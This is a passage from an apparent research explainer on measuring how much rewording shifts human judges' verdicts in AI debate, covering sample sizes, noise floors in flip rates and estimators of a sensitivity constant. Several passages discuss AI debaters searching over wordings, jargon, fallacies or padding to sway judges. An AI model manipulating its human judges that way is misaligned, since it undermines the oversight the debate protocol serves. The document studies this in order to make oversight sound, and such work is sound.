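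| Judges who each read every debate | 4 debates | 24 debates | 48 debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 384 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,536 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

With four debates, an experimenter has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10-point average shift, however many judges take part. With 24 debates, going from 384 judges to 1,536 barely improves the estimate. Using 48 debates with 96 judges gives about as good an estimate as using 24 debates with unlimited judges.

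Experiments on language show the same limit. *Power contours* (2019), a paper on choosing sample sizes, notes that the number and variability of the stimuli cap statistical power even with infinitely many participants. In *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), simulations of one online experiment gave less than 60% power with 20 items and 96 participants, but more than 80% with 90 items and 45 participants.

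Here is the calculation for the 24-debate design, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point average shift:

1. The standard error must again be about 3.57 points, which is a variance of 12.8.
2. Variation between debates contributes 100/24, or 4.2.
3. Variation between paraphrases contributes 100/72, or 1.4.
4. This leaves 7.2 for the judges, who contribute 13,333/(24J), or 556/J.
5. J must therefore be at least 556/7.2, or 78 judges after rounding up.

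If judges also differ in their response to editing, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the number of judges needed rises to 92. The schedules and labels require a multiple of 48, so the experimenter should recruit 96, for a total of 2,304 readings.

The result depends heavily on τ. If the shift varies between debates by 20 points instead of 10, the debates alone contribute a variance of 16.7, which is above the 12.8 limit, so no number of judges would be enough. A pilot with many debates and few judges per debate would give a better estimate of τ than one with few debates and many judges.

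Reading 24 debates may be too much for one person. Debates in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were roughly 600 to 800 words long, and reading 24 of that length would take well over an hour. Longer debates that take half an hour each would take 12 hours. The experimenter can give each judge three of the six blocks and recruit 192 judges, which keeps the total number of readings the same.

Spreading the same number of readings over more debates would be even better. If 96 judges each read 24 debates out of a pool of 48, the standard error falls from 3.4 points to 2.9. Reaching 2.9 with only 24 debates would take about 185 judges. *This House Debates AI*, which compared a language model with experienced human debaters, took this approach, using 100 debates with only five raters for each.

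This design estimates the average shift efficiently but the shift in any single debate imprecisely. With 96 judges and 24 debates, 24 judges read each version of a debate, so the measured shift for one paraphrase has a standard error of about 14 points. The largest of the 72 measured shifts could easily be 30 points even if no paraphrase had any effect. Reducing that standard error to 3.6 points would take roughly 1,570 judges who each read all 24 debates.

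## How much of a changed verdict is chance?

The flip rate is the share of verdict pairs in which the verdict on the edited text differs from the verdict on the original. It is easy to understand but can badly mislead, because some verdicts would change even without an edit.

Suppose a judge decides for Alice with probability 0.7 given her original argument about Bali and 0.8 given an edited version, and that all verdicts are independent. Two verdicts on the original will then differ, with one for Alice and one for Bob, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

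| Pair of verdicts | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Both on the original | 42% |
| Both on the edited version | 32% |
| One on each version | 38% |

An experimenter who compared the 38% with the 42% would conclude that the edit had no effect, or even made verdicts steadier, although it moved the verdict probability by 10 points.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Write p for the verdict probability on the original and q for the verdict probability on the edited version. If the verdicts are independent:

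- flip rate between versions = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq
- average repeat flip rate = [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] / 2 = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the average repeat flip rate from the flip rate between wordings leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². In the example, this is 0.38 − 0.37 = 0.01. The square root gives the size of the shift, 0.1 or 10 points, but not its direction.

The calculation needs unchanged-text trials for both versions. Subtracting only the original's repeat flip rate gives 0.38 − 0.42 = −0.04, which is impossible because a squared shift can't be negative. Subtracting only the edited version's rate gives 0.06, which implies a shift of about 24 points. The trials also have to use the same arguments as the edits, because the repeat flip rate depends on how divided judges are. It is 50% when the verdict probability is 0.5 and 18% when it is 0.9.

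For a single argument, flip rates are a very inefficient way to measure how much rewording shifts verdicts. A 10-point shift raises the flip rate by only one percentage point, and it would take about 73,000 separate pairs of verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Comparing the average verdicts on the two versions would take about 580 verdicts for the same chance of detecting the shift.

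The correction is more useful across many arguments, because positive and negative shifts don't cancel once they are squared. For three edits with shifts of +10, −10 and 0 points, the average squared shift is 0.0067, whose square root is about 8 points. Averaging the sizes of the measured shifts would be misleading, because chance alone makes those sizes positive. In the design with 24 debates and 96 judges, each paraphrase's shift has a standard error of about 14 points, so the average measured size would be about 11 points even if no edit had any effect.

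That design already contains the necessary controls. Each version of a debate has 24 readers, which gives 276 pairs of people who read the same text. Any two versions give 576 pairs in which each person read a different version. The experimenter can therefore calculate all the flip rates without asking anyone to read a debate twice.

### What happens when judges remember

The correction assumes that the two verdicts in a pair are independent. This is reasonable for two judges who work separately, but a judge who gives both verdicts may remember the first.

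Suppose an edit has no effect and the verdict probability is 0.7 on both versions. When judges return to read identical text, half of them recognise it and repeat their verdict. When they return to read the edited version, only 30% do so, because the new wording makes the debate less familiar. The repeat flip rate falls from 42% to 21%, while the flip rate between versions falls only to 29.4%. The difference of 8.4 percentage points wrongly implies that the edit shifted the verdict probability by 29 points.

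If memory is equally strong for both versions, the error is smaller and in the opposite direction. For example, if 40% of judges repeat their earlier verdict in either case, a true shift of 10 points is measured as 7.7.

Researchers who ask people the same question twice often try to disguise the repetition. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants made 60 choices between patients in each session, including a few repeats. The researchers randomly swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

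A debate is harder to disguise, because swapping the speeches could change the verdict and the experimenter would then count an order effect as noise. Waiting several weeks between verdicts is safer than disguising the text. The experimenter can randomly assign returning judges to four equal groups: original then original, original then edited, edited then original, and edited then edited. The first and last groups, which read the same text twice, measure the noise floor. All four groups have the same delay, so forgetting and changes of opinion over time affect them alike, but a difference in how well judges recognise the two texts could still bias the result.

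*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that retesting also takes time and money, and that people may become careless or lower their standards as they tire. Carelessness makes more verdicts change by chance, so judges in every group should do the same amount of work in the second session.

### Disagreement between judges and inconsistency within one judge

Two pools of judges can have the same verdict probability for Alice, say 0.7, in different ways. In the first pool, every judge has a 70% chance of choosing her on each reading. In the second, 70% of judges always choose Alice and 30% always choose Bob. In either pool, two judges drawn at random disagree 42% of the time. But if the same judge reads the debate twice, with no memory of the first verdict, the verdicts differ 42% of the time in the first pool and never in the second.

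Most pools probably fall somewhere in between. If V is the variance of the judges' individual verdict probabilities, then

disagreement between two judges = inconsistency within one judge + 2V.

V is 0 in the first pool and 0.21 in the second, so in the second pool the whole 42% comes from lasting differences between people. The noise floor an experimenter has to subtract is the disagreement between judges when measuring flips between different judges, and the inconsistency within a judge when measuring changes in one judge's verdicts.

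The within-judge calculation can also detect effects that cancel out in the pool. Suppose every judge starts with a verdict probability of 0.5, and an edit raises it to 0.7 for half of them and lowers it to 0.3 for the other half. The pool's verdict probability stays at 0.5, but each judge's verdicts on the two versions differ 50% of the time, compared with an average repeat flip rate of 46%. The difference of 0.04 is the square of each judge's 0.2 shift.

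Few researchers measure how consistent each person's answers are. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Of more than 80,000 papers, only 56 reported asking the same person the same question twice. Repeating questions could help researchers distinguish differences of opinion from random error.

The best measurements come from surveys. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) replicated eight political science experiments in which people chose between two options, such as election candidates, each described by a list of features. After five choices, respondents saw the first pair again with the left and right options swapped. They chose the same option 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight experiments.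 The noise floor was therefore about 23%, even though respondents answered the two questions only moments apart.

Memory probably had little effect on these results. None of the 9,472 people in the project's surveys reported noticing a repeated question, even when researchers asked them to explain their choices.

Clayton and colleagues also compared these choices with simpler questions, repeating both after about a week. People made the same choice between candidates 79.5% of the time, but gave the same answers to questions about their party and policy preferences 86.7% to 97.4% of the time. Judging a debate, like choosing between candidates, involves weighing several considerations, so a noise floor near 20% is a reasonable guess for planning an experiment. The true figure could be much lower if the debate contains a clear refutation.

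The survey researchers then corrected their estimates for this inconsistency. They assumed that each person has a true preference but gives the opposite answer with probability τ. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, a person gives the same answer twice with probability 1 − 2τ(1 − τ), so 77% agreement implies a τ of about 13%. These errors shrink a difference between two averages to about 0.73 (1 − 2τ) of its true size, so dividing by this factor recovers the difference in true preferences.

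An experimenter studying debate should not correct the shift this way, because debaters' rewards depend on the verdicts judges actually give, including mistaken ones. If an edit moves those verdicts by 10 points, the corrected shift would be almost 14, more than a debater could gain from the edit.

### How often do debate judges disagree?

In *This House Debates AI*, five raters independently picked the winner of each Oxford-style debate. Five verdicts form ten pairs. None of these pairs disagree in a 5–0 split, four disagree in a 4–1 split, and six disagree in a 3–2 split. Averaging the share of disagreeing pairs over 100 debates would estimate how often two raters disagree, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

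The noise floor cannot be calculated from the study's headline result, a 51.2% win rate for the language model. If raters agreed unanimously in every debate, and the model won 51 debates and the humans 49, the win rate would be 51% and the noise floor would be zero. Raters who tossed coins could produce the same win rate with a noise floor of 50%.

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often judges disagree. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories. At those rates, two randomly chosen readers of the same story would disagree between 40% and 50% of the time, or 44% on average. These readers saw several different debates about each story, and pooling debates with different verdict probabilities can only raise the calculated disagreement. The noise floor for a single text is therefore probably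 somewhat below 44%, but still high enough that a raw flip rate of 40% would not be evidence of sensitivity to wording. Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment cannot show how much of the disagreement arose because individual judges were inconsistent.

Some studies report agreement as a coefficient that corrects for chance. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance. If each rater has a 70% chance of picking the first speaker in every debate, two raters agree 58% of the time, but alpha is about 0. The flip-rate correction therefore needs the raw share of pairs that disagree, which can't be calculated from alpha alone.

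### Verdict, confidence or probability?

A binary verdict is the simplest response to record and the one that determines who wins. But it contains little information, since a judge who barely prefers Alice gives the same verdict as one who is certain.

A confidence rating adds some of that information. Carro and colleagues asked human judges to choose an answer and then rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). Judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but 74.0% when their confidence was at least 75. Accuracy was only slightly higher, 75.0%, when confidence was at least 85, so we cannot read these ratings as probabilities of being right.

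The third option is to ask the judge directly for a probability. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a language-model judge names a debater and adds a percentage, such as 91%. If the debaters are Alice and Bob, an experimenter can put all the answers on one scale by recording 91% for Alice as 0.91 and 91% for Bob as 0.09.

Stated probabilities often vary less than binary verdicts, so using them can reduce the number of judges an experiment needs. When judges are evenly divided, binary verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5. If stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a 10-point change takes about 283 judges instead of 785. The saving disappears if the same edit moves verdicts by 10 points but stated probabilities by only 6, because a smaller change takes more judges to detect.

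Averaging judges' stated probabilities does not estimate the verdict probability, which is how often they would reach a given verdict on repeated readings. A judge who is 60% sure that Alice is right, and who would side with her on every reading, has a stated probability of 0.6 but a verdict probability of 1. An edit that lowers this judge's certainty from 60% to 52% changes no verdicts, while one that lowers it from 52% to 48% changes every verdict. The problem remains even if judges are well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 80% of the time when they say 80%, because calibration concerns how often they are right and not how often they would repeat a verdict. The human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* were well calibrated, which shows that people can use such a scale sensibly.

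Judges also use rating scales differently. One may give 100 whenever the answer seems clear, while another never goes above 80. These habits mostly cancel out when the same judge rates both versions, but add noise when different judges do. Wording could also affect ratings more than it affects verdicts. In the Oxford-style debates, the language model generally scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality but won only about half the time.

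Experimenters need to measure the noise floor for ratings separately. In the study that used Krippendorff's alpha, people re-rated some pairs of texts after a long delay, with the order reversed, and their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The correction for flip rates also works for ratings if the experimenter replaces the flip rate with the average squared difference between two ratings. It does not work with absolute differences, like those in that study.

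To estimate L, the experimenter should ask judges for a binary verdict first and a probability second, so that the second question cannot influence the verdict. The experimenter can then calculate the shift from the verdicts and use the probabilities to detect edits that make judges less certain without changing their choice. The probabilities matter more if the protocol uses them. Carro and colleagues tested a vote that gave some judges more weight than others. If such a vote were weighted by confidence, an edit could change the result without changing any judge's verdict.

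## How is the sensitivity constant estimated?

An experiment on rewording produces a list of measured shifts, each with the size of its edit. L is the steepest shift that any edit can cause, relative to its size. Write p(x) for the verdict probability on text x, and s(x, x′) for the size of the edit that turns x into x′. Then

L = the largest value of |p(x′) − p(x)| / s(x, x′)

over all pairs of different texts x and x′ in a stated class. This has the same form as the definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lipschitz constant*, with edit size in place of the distance between two numbers.

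Suppose a rewrite at distance 0.25 from the original argument moves the verdict probability from 0.60 to 0.70. The sensitivity constant L is then at least 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. Suppose another rewrite, also at distance 0.25 from the original, moves the probability from 0.60 to 0.50. If the two rewrites are only 0.3 apart, comparing them shows that L is at least 0.20/0.3, or about 0.67. An experimenter who compares each rewrite only with the original can therefore miss the pair that gives the highest lower bound on L.

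A value of L means nothing until the experimenter has fixed three things:

- **The judge pool.** Trained judges and novices can have different constants on the same texts.
- **The class of texts.** This covers both the arguments and the permitted edits. Allowing more edits can raise L but never lower it, so L for one model's paraphrases may be far below L for everything a debater might write.
- **The measure of edit size and its units.** If s is the share of words changed, an L of 0.2 allows a 50-word argument to shift by 0.004 per word and a 500-word argument by 0.0004 per word.

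### A simulated experiment

It is easiest to compare estimators on data for which the right answer is known. Suppose an experimenter simulates verdicts on 100 arguments, with one edit of each:

- Judges are evenly divided on every original.
- Fifty edits have size 0.1 and fifty have size 0.8.
- Each edit has its own slope, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and +0.2. The true shift is the slope times the edit size.
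- Twenty judges read each version and nobody reads two texts, which makes 4,000 readings.

The sensitivity constant L is 0.2 because no slope is steeper than that. The largest true shifts in verdicts are about 16 points. Half the edits help the side that uses them, and the other half hurt it.

Here is what the main estimators would typically give, calculated from the probabilities in the simulation.

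| Estimator | True value | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 0 | 0 ± 0.03 |
| Standard deviation of the slopes | 0.115 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| 95th percentile of \|shift\|/s, large edits only | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| The same percentile after correcting for noise | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Largest \|shift\|/s, large edits only | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Largest \|shift\|/s, all edits | 0.20 | 4 |

### The average slope and the spread of slopes

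The usual analysis is a logistic regression of verdicts on edit size:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + (β + bⱼₖ)s + other terms

β is the average slope, and bⱼₖ is how far the slope for paraphrase k of argument j differs from that average. The other terms are the crossed random effects and controls from the counterbalanced design. The slopes are in log odds. For small shifts, multiplying a slope by p(1 − p), where p is the verdict probability, converts it to a change in probability. At an even split, this is the same as dividing by 4. At p = 0.95, the same slope moves the probability only about a fifth as far, so judges look insensitive when the arguments are one-sided.

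In the simulation, the average slope β is zero because helpful and harmful edits cancel. The regression would estimate β with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.06. That interval is correct for β, but an experimenter who took 0.06 as an upper limit on L would underestimate L by a factor of three.

The useful part of the model is the spread of bⱼₖ. Squaring the shifts stops them cancelling, and the average squared shift at a given edit size is approximately

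noise variance + (β² + τ²)s²,

where β and τ are now in units of probability, and τ is the standard deviation of the slopes. With 20 judges per version, the noise variance is 0.25/20 + 0.25/20 = 0.025. Edits of size 0.8 have an average squared shift of about 0.0335. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0085, dividing by 0.64 gives 0.0133, and the square root is 0.115, the correct value.

A single experiment of this size would estimate τ badly. In about one run in ten, the noise variance would exceed the average squared shift, so the estimate of τ would be zero. With 200 judges per version, the estimate would usually be within about 0.012 of the truth, but that would require 40,000 readings.

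Even a perfect estimate of τ doesn't give L. Most software assumes random slopes follow a normal distribution, which has no largest value. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.115 puts 95% of slopes within 0.23 of zero but one in a million beyond 0.56. The simulated slopes have the same standard deviation and never exceed 0.2. The difference between 0.2 and 0.56 comes entirely from an assumption about extreme slopes, and 100 edits provide almost no information about them.

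### A high percentile

An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by estimating a high percentile of |shift|/s instead of its maximum. In the simulation, the 95th percentile is 0.19, so |shift|/s is at most 0.19 for 95% of the edits.

Noise makes the raw percentile far too high. For edits of size 0.8, the measured ratios have a standard deviation of 0.229, compared with 0.115 for the true slopes, and the 95th percentile of the measured ratios is about 0.45. A simple correction multiplies every ratio by 0.115/0.229 to give the ratios the right spread, which lowers the percentile to 0.23. The accuracy of this correction depends on the estimate of τ, so most runs would give a value between 0.11 and 0.30. The corrected percentile is still a little too high because the correction keeps the shape of the noisy distribution.

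The small edits are useless here because dividing by 0.1 multiplies the noise by ten. Their ratios have a standard error of 1.58, several times larger than any true slope.

### Why the largest ratio fails

Using the largest ratio in the data, as the definition of L suggests, can overestimate L because the measured shifts are noisy. Suppose that no edit has any effect. With 20 judges per version, each measured shift still has a standard error of √0.025, or about 0.16. The largest of 100 such shifts will be a little over 0.4 by chance, so an experimenter would wrongly report that rewording can move verdicts by 40 percentage points.

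Dividing by edit size makes this much worse. Among the fifty simulated edits of size 0.1, the largest measured shift is typically about 0.4, which gives a ratio of 4, twenty times the true L. To measure ratios for these edits as precisely as for edits of size 0.8, the experimenter would need 64 times as many judges, or 1,280 per version instead of 20.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020), a paper on control systems, corrects the largest ratio by subtracting the greatest possible noise from the difference in outputs and adding the greatest possible error in the inputs to the distance between them before dividing. It replaces a negative result with zero. Verdict noise has no such limit, but an experimenter could subtract about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.55, to make a false alarm among 100 edits unlikely. Few runs of the simulation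 would contain a shift that large, so the corrected estimate would usually be 0, compared with 4 from the same data without the correction and a true value of 0.2.

Without noise, the largest ratio could only underestimate the sensitivity constant. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that, for neural networks, a maximum over sampled points is always a lower bound on the true maximum. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because the data don't limit how much larger the ratio could be for an untested edit.

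Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, concludes that noisy data cannot give an upper limit on the constant while some points remain unsampled. A lower limit is possible. Keslin's method looks for the smallest constant λ that could explain the data:

1. Choose a value of λ and consider every function whose slope never exceeds it.
2. For each function, add up the distances between its values and the measured averages, in standard errors.
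3. Reject λ if even the closest function is too far from the data to blame on noise.
4. Report the smallest λ that survives.

With 20 judges per version, the simulated experiment would usually be unable to rule out λ = 0, because judges who ignored wording completely could have produced the same verdicts. The proof also assumes normally distributed measurements, and averages of 20 binary verdicts are only approximately normal. Even if they were closer to normal, the experiment would still have too few judges to rule out λ = 0 reliably.

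### Extrapolating to edits nobody tested

The largest values in a sample often follow a regular pattern, and extreme-value theory uses it to estimate values beyond the sample. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, applied the theory to slopes. Their method, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) lays it out, has three steps:

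1. Sample n pairs of points, calculate the slope for each pair, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this m times to get m maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the estimate of the constant.

For a reverse Weibull distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most y is

exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) when y is below a, and 1 otherwise.

The end point is a, while b and c set the scale and shape. Suppose the experimenter knew the simulated slopes exactly and took them in batches of ten. The largest slope in a batch would average about 0.18, and the maxima would roughly follow this distribution with a = 0.2, b = 0.02 and c = 1. The end point, 0.2, equals L, even though the largest slope in a typical batch is smaller.

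This result does not hold when the measured ratios are noisy. In principle, twenty judges could by chance all reject an original that another twenty all accept after editing, so the measured ratio for an edit of size 0.1 can be as high as 10. If the experimenter fits the distribution to measured ratios, its end point reflects this noise rather than the judges' sensitivity.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) treats the constant as finite only if a statistical test finds no significant departure from the reverse Weibull shape. This test can expose a bad fit, but would rarely reject one with only a handful of maxima.

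The best-known version of the method is CLEVER, a score for how much an image must change before a neural network classifies it differently. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replaced slopes between pairs of points with gradients, which give the rate of change at a single point. They took 500 batches of 1,024 gradients around each image. A computer can calculate these 512,000 gradients exactly, but getting as many slopes from people, with 20 judges per version, would take more than 20 million readings. Text also doesn't have gradients, because nobody can change a word by an infinitely small amount.

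The comparison with Wood and Zhang's original method suggests that experiments on wording may also underestimate the constant, because they can measure only slopes between pairs of texts. In one test on images of handwritten digits, the slope method implied that an attacker would have to change some pixel by 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1. A real attack needed an average of only 0.313, so the slope method had badly underestimated the constant. Random pairs probably missed the steepest directions, because an image with 784 pixels can change in so many directions. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating the constant from random samples gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the function. An argument can also vary in many ways, so random paraphrases will probably miss the wordings that move the verdict most.

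CLEVER did better, but it didn't produce a guarantee. For one large network, in up to a quarter of the images, an attack had already found a harmful change smaller than CLEVER's estimate of the smallest one. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER also makes some networks look more robust than they are because their gradients are uninformative. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply by the method's developers, argues that sampling many points around each image is likely to include some where the gradient is informative. It accepts that a network with a staircase-shaped layer needs separate treatment, since the usual software cannot calculate a gradient there. A judge who ignores almost every rewording but reacts strongly to one word resembles such a layer, and random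 paraphrases would mostly leave that judge's verdict unchanged.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how well extrapolation can work under good conditions. For each query, they calculated the probability that a language model would respond in an undesired way. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that modelled all the scores, not just the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

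A factor of ten is the difference between a 3-point shift and a 30-point one. Jones and colleagues also had two advantages over an experimenter with human judges: they could read most probabilities directly from the model, and they drew the small and large samples from the same source. A debater in training keeps changing its wordings, so its later arguments may not come from the distribution the experimenter sampled.

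### Shrinking and re-testing the worst edits

Picking the edit with the largest measured shift creates a winner's curse, because that edit probably looks worst partly by luck. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two errors that this can cause in tests of competing treatments. Suppose the picked edit has a measured shift of 0.40 and a true shift of 0.02, while the largest true shift among the tested edits is 0.16. The measured shift is then 0.38 too high as an estimate of the picked edit's true shift, and 0.24 too high as an estimate of the largest true shift. The two errors differ by 0.14 because the picked edit's true shift is that much smaller than the largest one.

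Shrinkage reduces the first error by pulling each measured shift towards the average, which is zero here. The multiplier is the share of the variance that is not noise:

τ²s² / (τ²s² + noise variance)

For edits of size 0.8, the shrinkage factor is 0.0085/0.0335, or about a quarter, so a measured shift of 0.40 becomes 0.10. For edits of size 0.1, the factor is about 0.005, so the same measured shift becomes 0.002. An experimenter who ranks edits by their shrunken ratios will therefore stop pursuing tiny edits that seemed to move the verdict only by chance.

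Shrinkage works well for choosing which edits to study further, but it is a poor way to estimate L because shrunken estimates vary less than the true shifts, so the largest of them tends to be too small. In the simulation, the highest measured ratio among the large edits, 0.57, shrinks to about 0.15. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments with several treatments, accordingly describes shrinkage as a partial correction.

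New verdicts are better evidence. The experimenter uses the first round only to choose suspects, then has fresh judges read them:

1. Choose the ten edits with the largest shrunken ratios, and note the direction of each shift.
2. Recruit 500 new judges for each version, which makes 10,000 readings and gives each shift a standard error of about 0.032.
3. Subtract 2.58 standard errors, or 0.08, from each new shift in the expected direction, and divide by the edit size.
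4. Report the largest result as a lower limit on L.

The 2.58 allows for ten chances of a false alarm and gives about 95% confidence. If the worst edit of size 0.8 now shows a shift of 0.15, L is at least (0.15 − 0.08)/0.8, or about 0.09. This bound is less than half the true value, but it doesn't depend on luck in the first round. Discarding the first-round verdicts wastes data and may not be worthwhile when the true effects are far apart. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was much better than the other. Cross-fitting, which uses each part of the data in turn for choosing and for measuring, did best when the treatments were similar.

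Re-testing only checks edits that are already in the set. To find worse ones, the experimenter could adapt the search method that Nazarov and colleagues built for neural networks. It divides the inputs into regions and samples more from those where the largest slope found so far is high, with a bonus for regions that vary a lot or have few samples. This beat uniform sampling with the same number of evaluations. For arguments, the regions could be writing styles. If confident rewrites produce the steepest shifts, most of the next batch should be confident rewrites. The search should use shrunken ratios, or it will concentrate on whichever style had the highest ratios by chance.

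### Errors in the measured edit size

Some measures of edit size are noisy, such as a rating from one person or the size that the experimenter requested in a prompt. Random error in s flattens a regression slope. Suppose every edit in the simulation helped the side that used it, with a true slope of 0.15. Edit sizes of 0.1 and 0.8 in equal numbers have a variance of 0.1225. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04, the estimated slope is

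0.15 × 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.04) = 0.113.

The same error can raise the largest ratio. An edit of true size 0.2 that shifts the verdict by 4 points, or 0.04, has a ratio of 0.2. If its measured size is 0.05, the ratio becomes 0.8. The same measurement errors could therefore lead an experimenter to underestimate the average slope and overestimate the largest ratio.

Averaging several ratings per edit helps. Word share avoids the problem because a computer can count it exactly.

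### What if one word reverses the verdict?

In the simulation, halving an edit halves its effect, but real judges may not respond so proportionally. Suppose Alice argues that a coat is dangerous because its lining is flammable, and an editor replaces "flammable" with "inflammable". The words mean the same thing, but some judges will take "inflammable" to mean "not flammable". If the argument has 50 words, changing one is an edit of size 0.02. If that edit lowers the verdict probability from 0.80 to 0.50, L is at least 0.30/0.02 = 15.

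L still exists, and it can't be above 50, because any two different 50-word arguments differ by at least one word and a verdict probability can't change by more than 1. But an L of 15 is too large to limit the effect of any edit that changes four or more of the 50 words. For an edit of size 0.1, which changes five words, it allows a shift of 1.5, and no shift can be larger than 1.

One remedy is to add a fixed allowance B for jumps:

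|shift| ≤ As + B

Mathematicians call a function that satisfies such a condition coarse-Lipschitz, as in *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025), or large-scale Lipschitz. *Metric geometry of locally compact groups* (2014) notes that such a function need not be continuous, so it can jump. The coat example satisfies the condition with A = 0.2 and B = 0.3, and an edit of size 0.1 can then shift the verdict by at most 32 points. But the limit never falls below 30 points, however small the edit. For a computation with Lipschitz constant K, the limit KLs becomes K(As + B), so restricting debaters to tiny edits no longer makes the output safe.

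Jumps show up in the regression of squared shifts if they are common. The average squared shift should approach the noise variance as edits get smaller, and if it stays higher, even small edits are moving verdicts. Rare jumps are almost undetectable this way. If one edit in 100 causes a 30-point jump, these jumps add only 0.0009 to the average squared shift, while the noise variance in the simulation is 0.025.

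An experimenter can also leave out pairs of texts that differ by less than a minimum size d, as *A submetric characterization of Rolewicz's property (β)* (2021) does for distances in general. If the condition with A and B holds, no remaining ratio can exceed A + B/d. With d = 0.5, the limit for the example is 0.2 + 0.3/0.5 = 0.8. Leaving out these pairs also removes the noisiest ratios, but the constant then doesn't limit how far a debater can move the verdict by changing one word.

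### A constant for most edits, or for one argument

The condition could be required to hold for all but a small fraction α of edits, rather than for every edit. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, relaxed a fairness rule for classifiers in this way. The strict rule requires similar people to have similar chances of a given decision, but it can hold for every pair in a sample and still fail in the population. The relaxed rule lets a fraction α of pairs violate it and adds a small allowance γ to the permitted difference. For suitable classes of classifier, it carries over from a large enough sample to the population. Rothblum and Yona use each person in only one pair so that the pairs are independent, and an experimenter testing rewordings can do the same by using one edit per argument.

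For example, the claim might be that at least 95% of edits satisfy |shift| ≤ 0.2s + 0.05. If 59 randomly chosen edits all satisfy this inequality, the experimenter can accept the claim with 95% confidence. This assumes that each shift is known precisely enough to tell whether the edit passes, and 20 judges per version are too few for that.

The bigger weakness is that α is the exception rate for randomly chosen edits, while debaters choose their edits to win. Even with α = 1%, a debater that tries 100 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one exception. The relaxed constant therefore shouldn't replace L when debaters can search over wordings.

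A local constant covers every edit in the class but only one argument. It is useful because arguments differ: judges may be steady on a clear refutation and easily swayed on a close question. Weng, Zhang and colleagues use local constants to calculate how far an image can change before its classification could change, and the same reasoning works for a majority of judges. If the verdict probability for Alice is p, above 1/2, and the local constant is L, no edit smaller than

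(p − 0.5)/L

can cost her the majority of the pool. With p = 0.70 and a local L of 0.4, she keeps it under any edit smaller than 0.5. If the experimenter had only a global constant of 2, set by some other argument, the guarantee would cover edits smaller than 0.1.

Measuring a local constant requires many edits of the same argument, and the result gives little information about other arguments. The method therefore suits an audit of a few important arguments better than training, where the debaters keep writing new ones.

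## What have experiments with human judges shown?

No published experiment seems to have measured how far human verdicts move when debate arguments are reworded to different degrees without changing their meaning. The Alignment Project likewise says it knows of no prior work. Some related research gives a rough idea of how large the shifts might be, but none of it yields a value for L.

### Debates rewritten in four styles

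The experiment by Liu and colleagues on detective-story debates comes closest to measuring the effect of rewording on human judges. To make each manipulated version, a language model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal from a plain debate in one of four styles, leaving the opening speeches and all the opponent's speeches unchanged. The average shift was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The four styles differ in how much they change besides wording.

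| Style | What changed | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Technical or legal terms for the same facts and reasons | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Anchoring | The speaker keeps returning to one early fact | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Deliberate errors of reasoning | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Padding | An extra supporting reason | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

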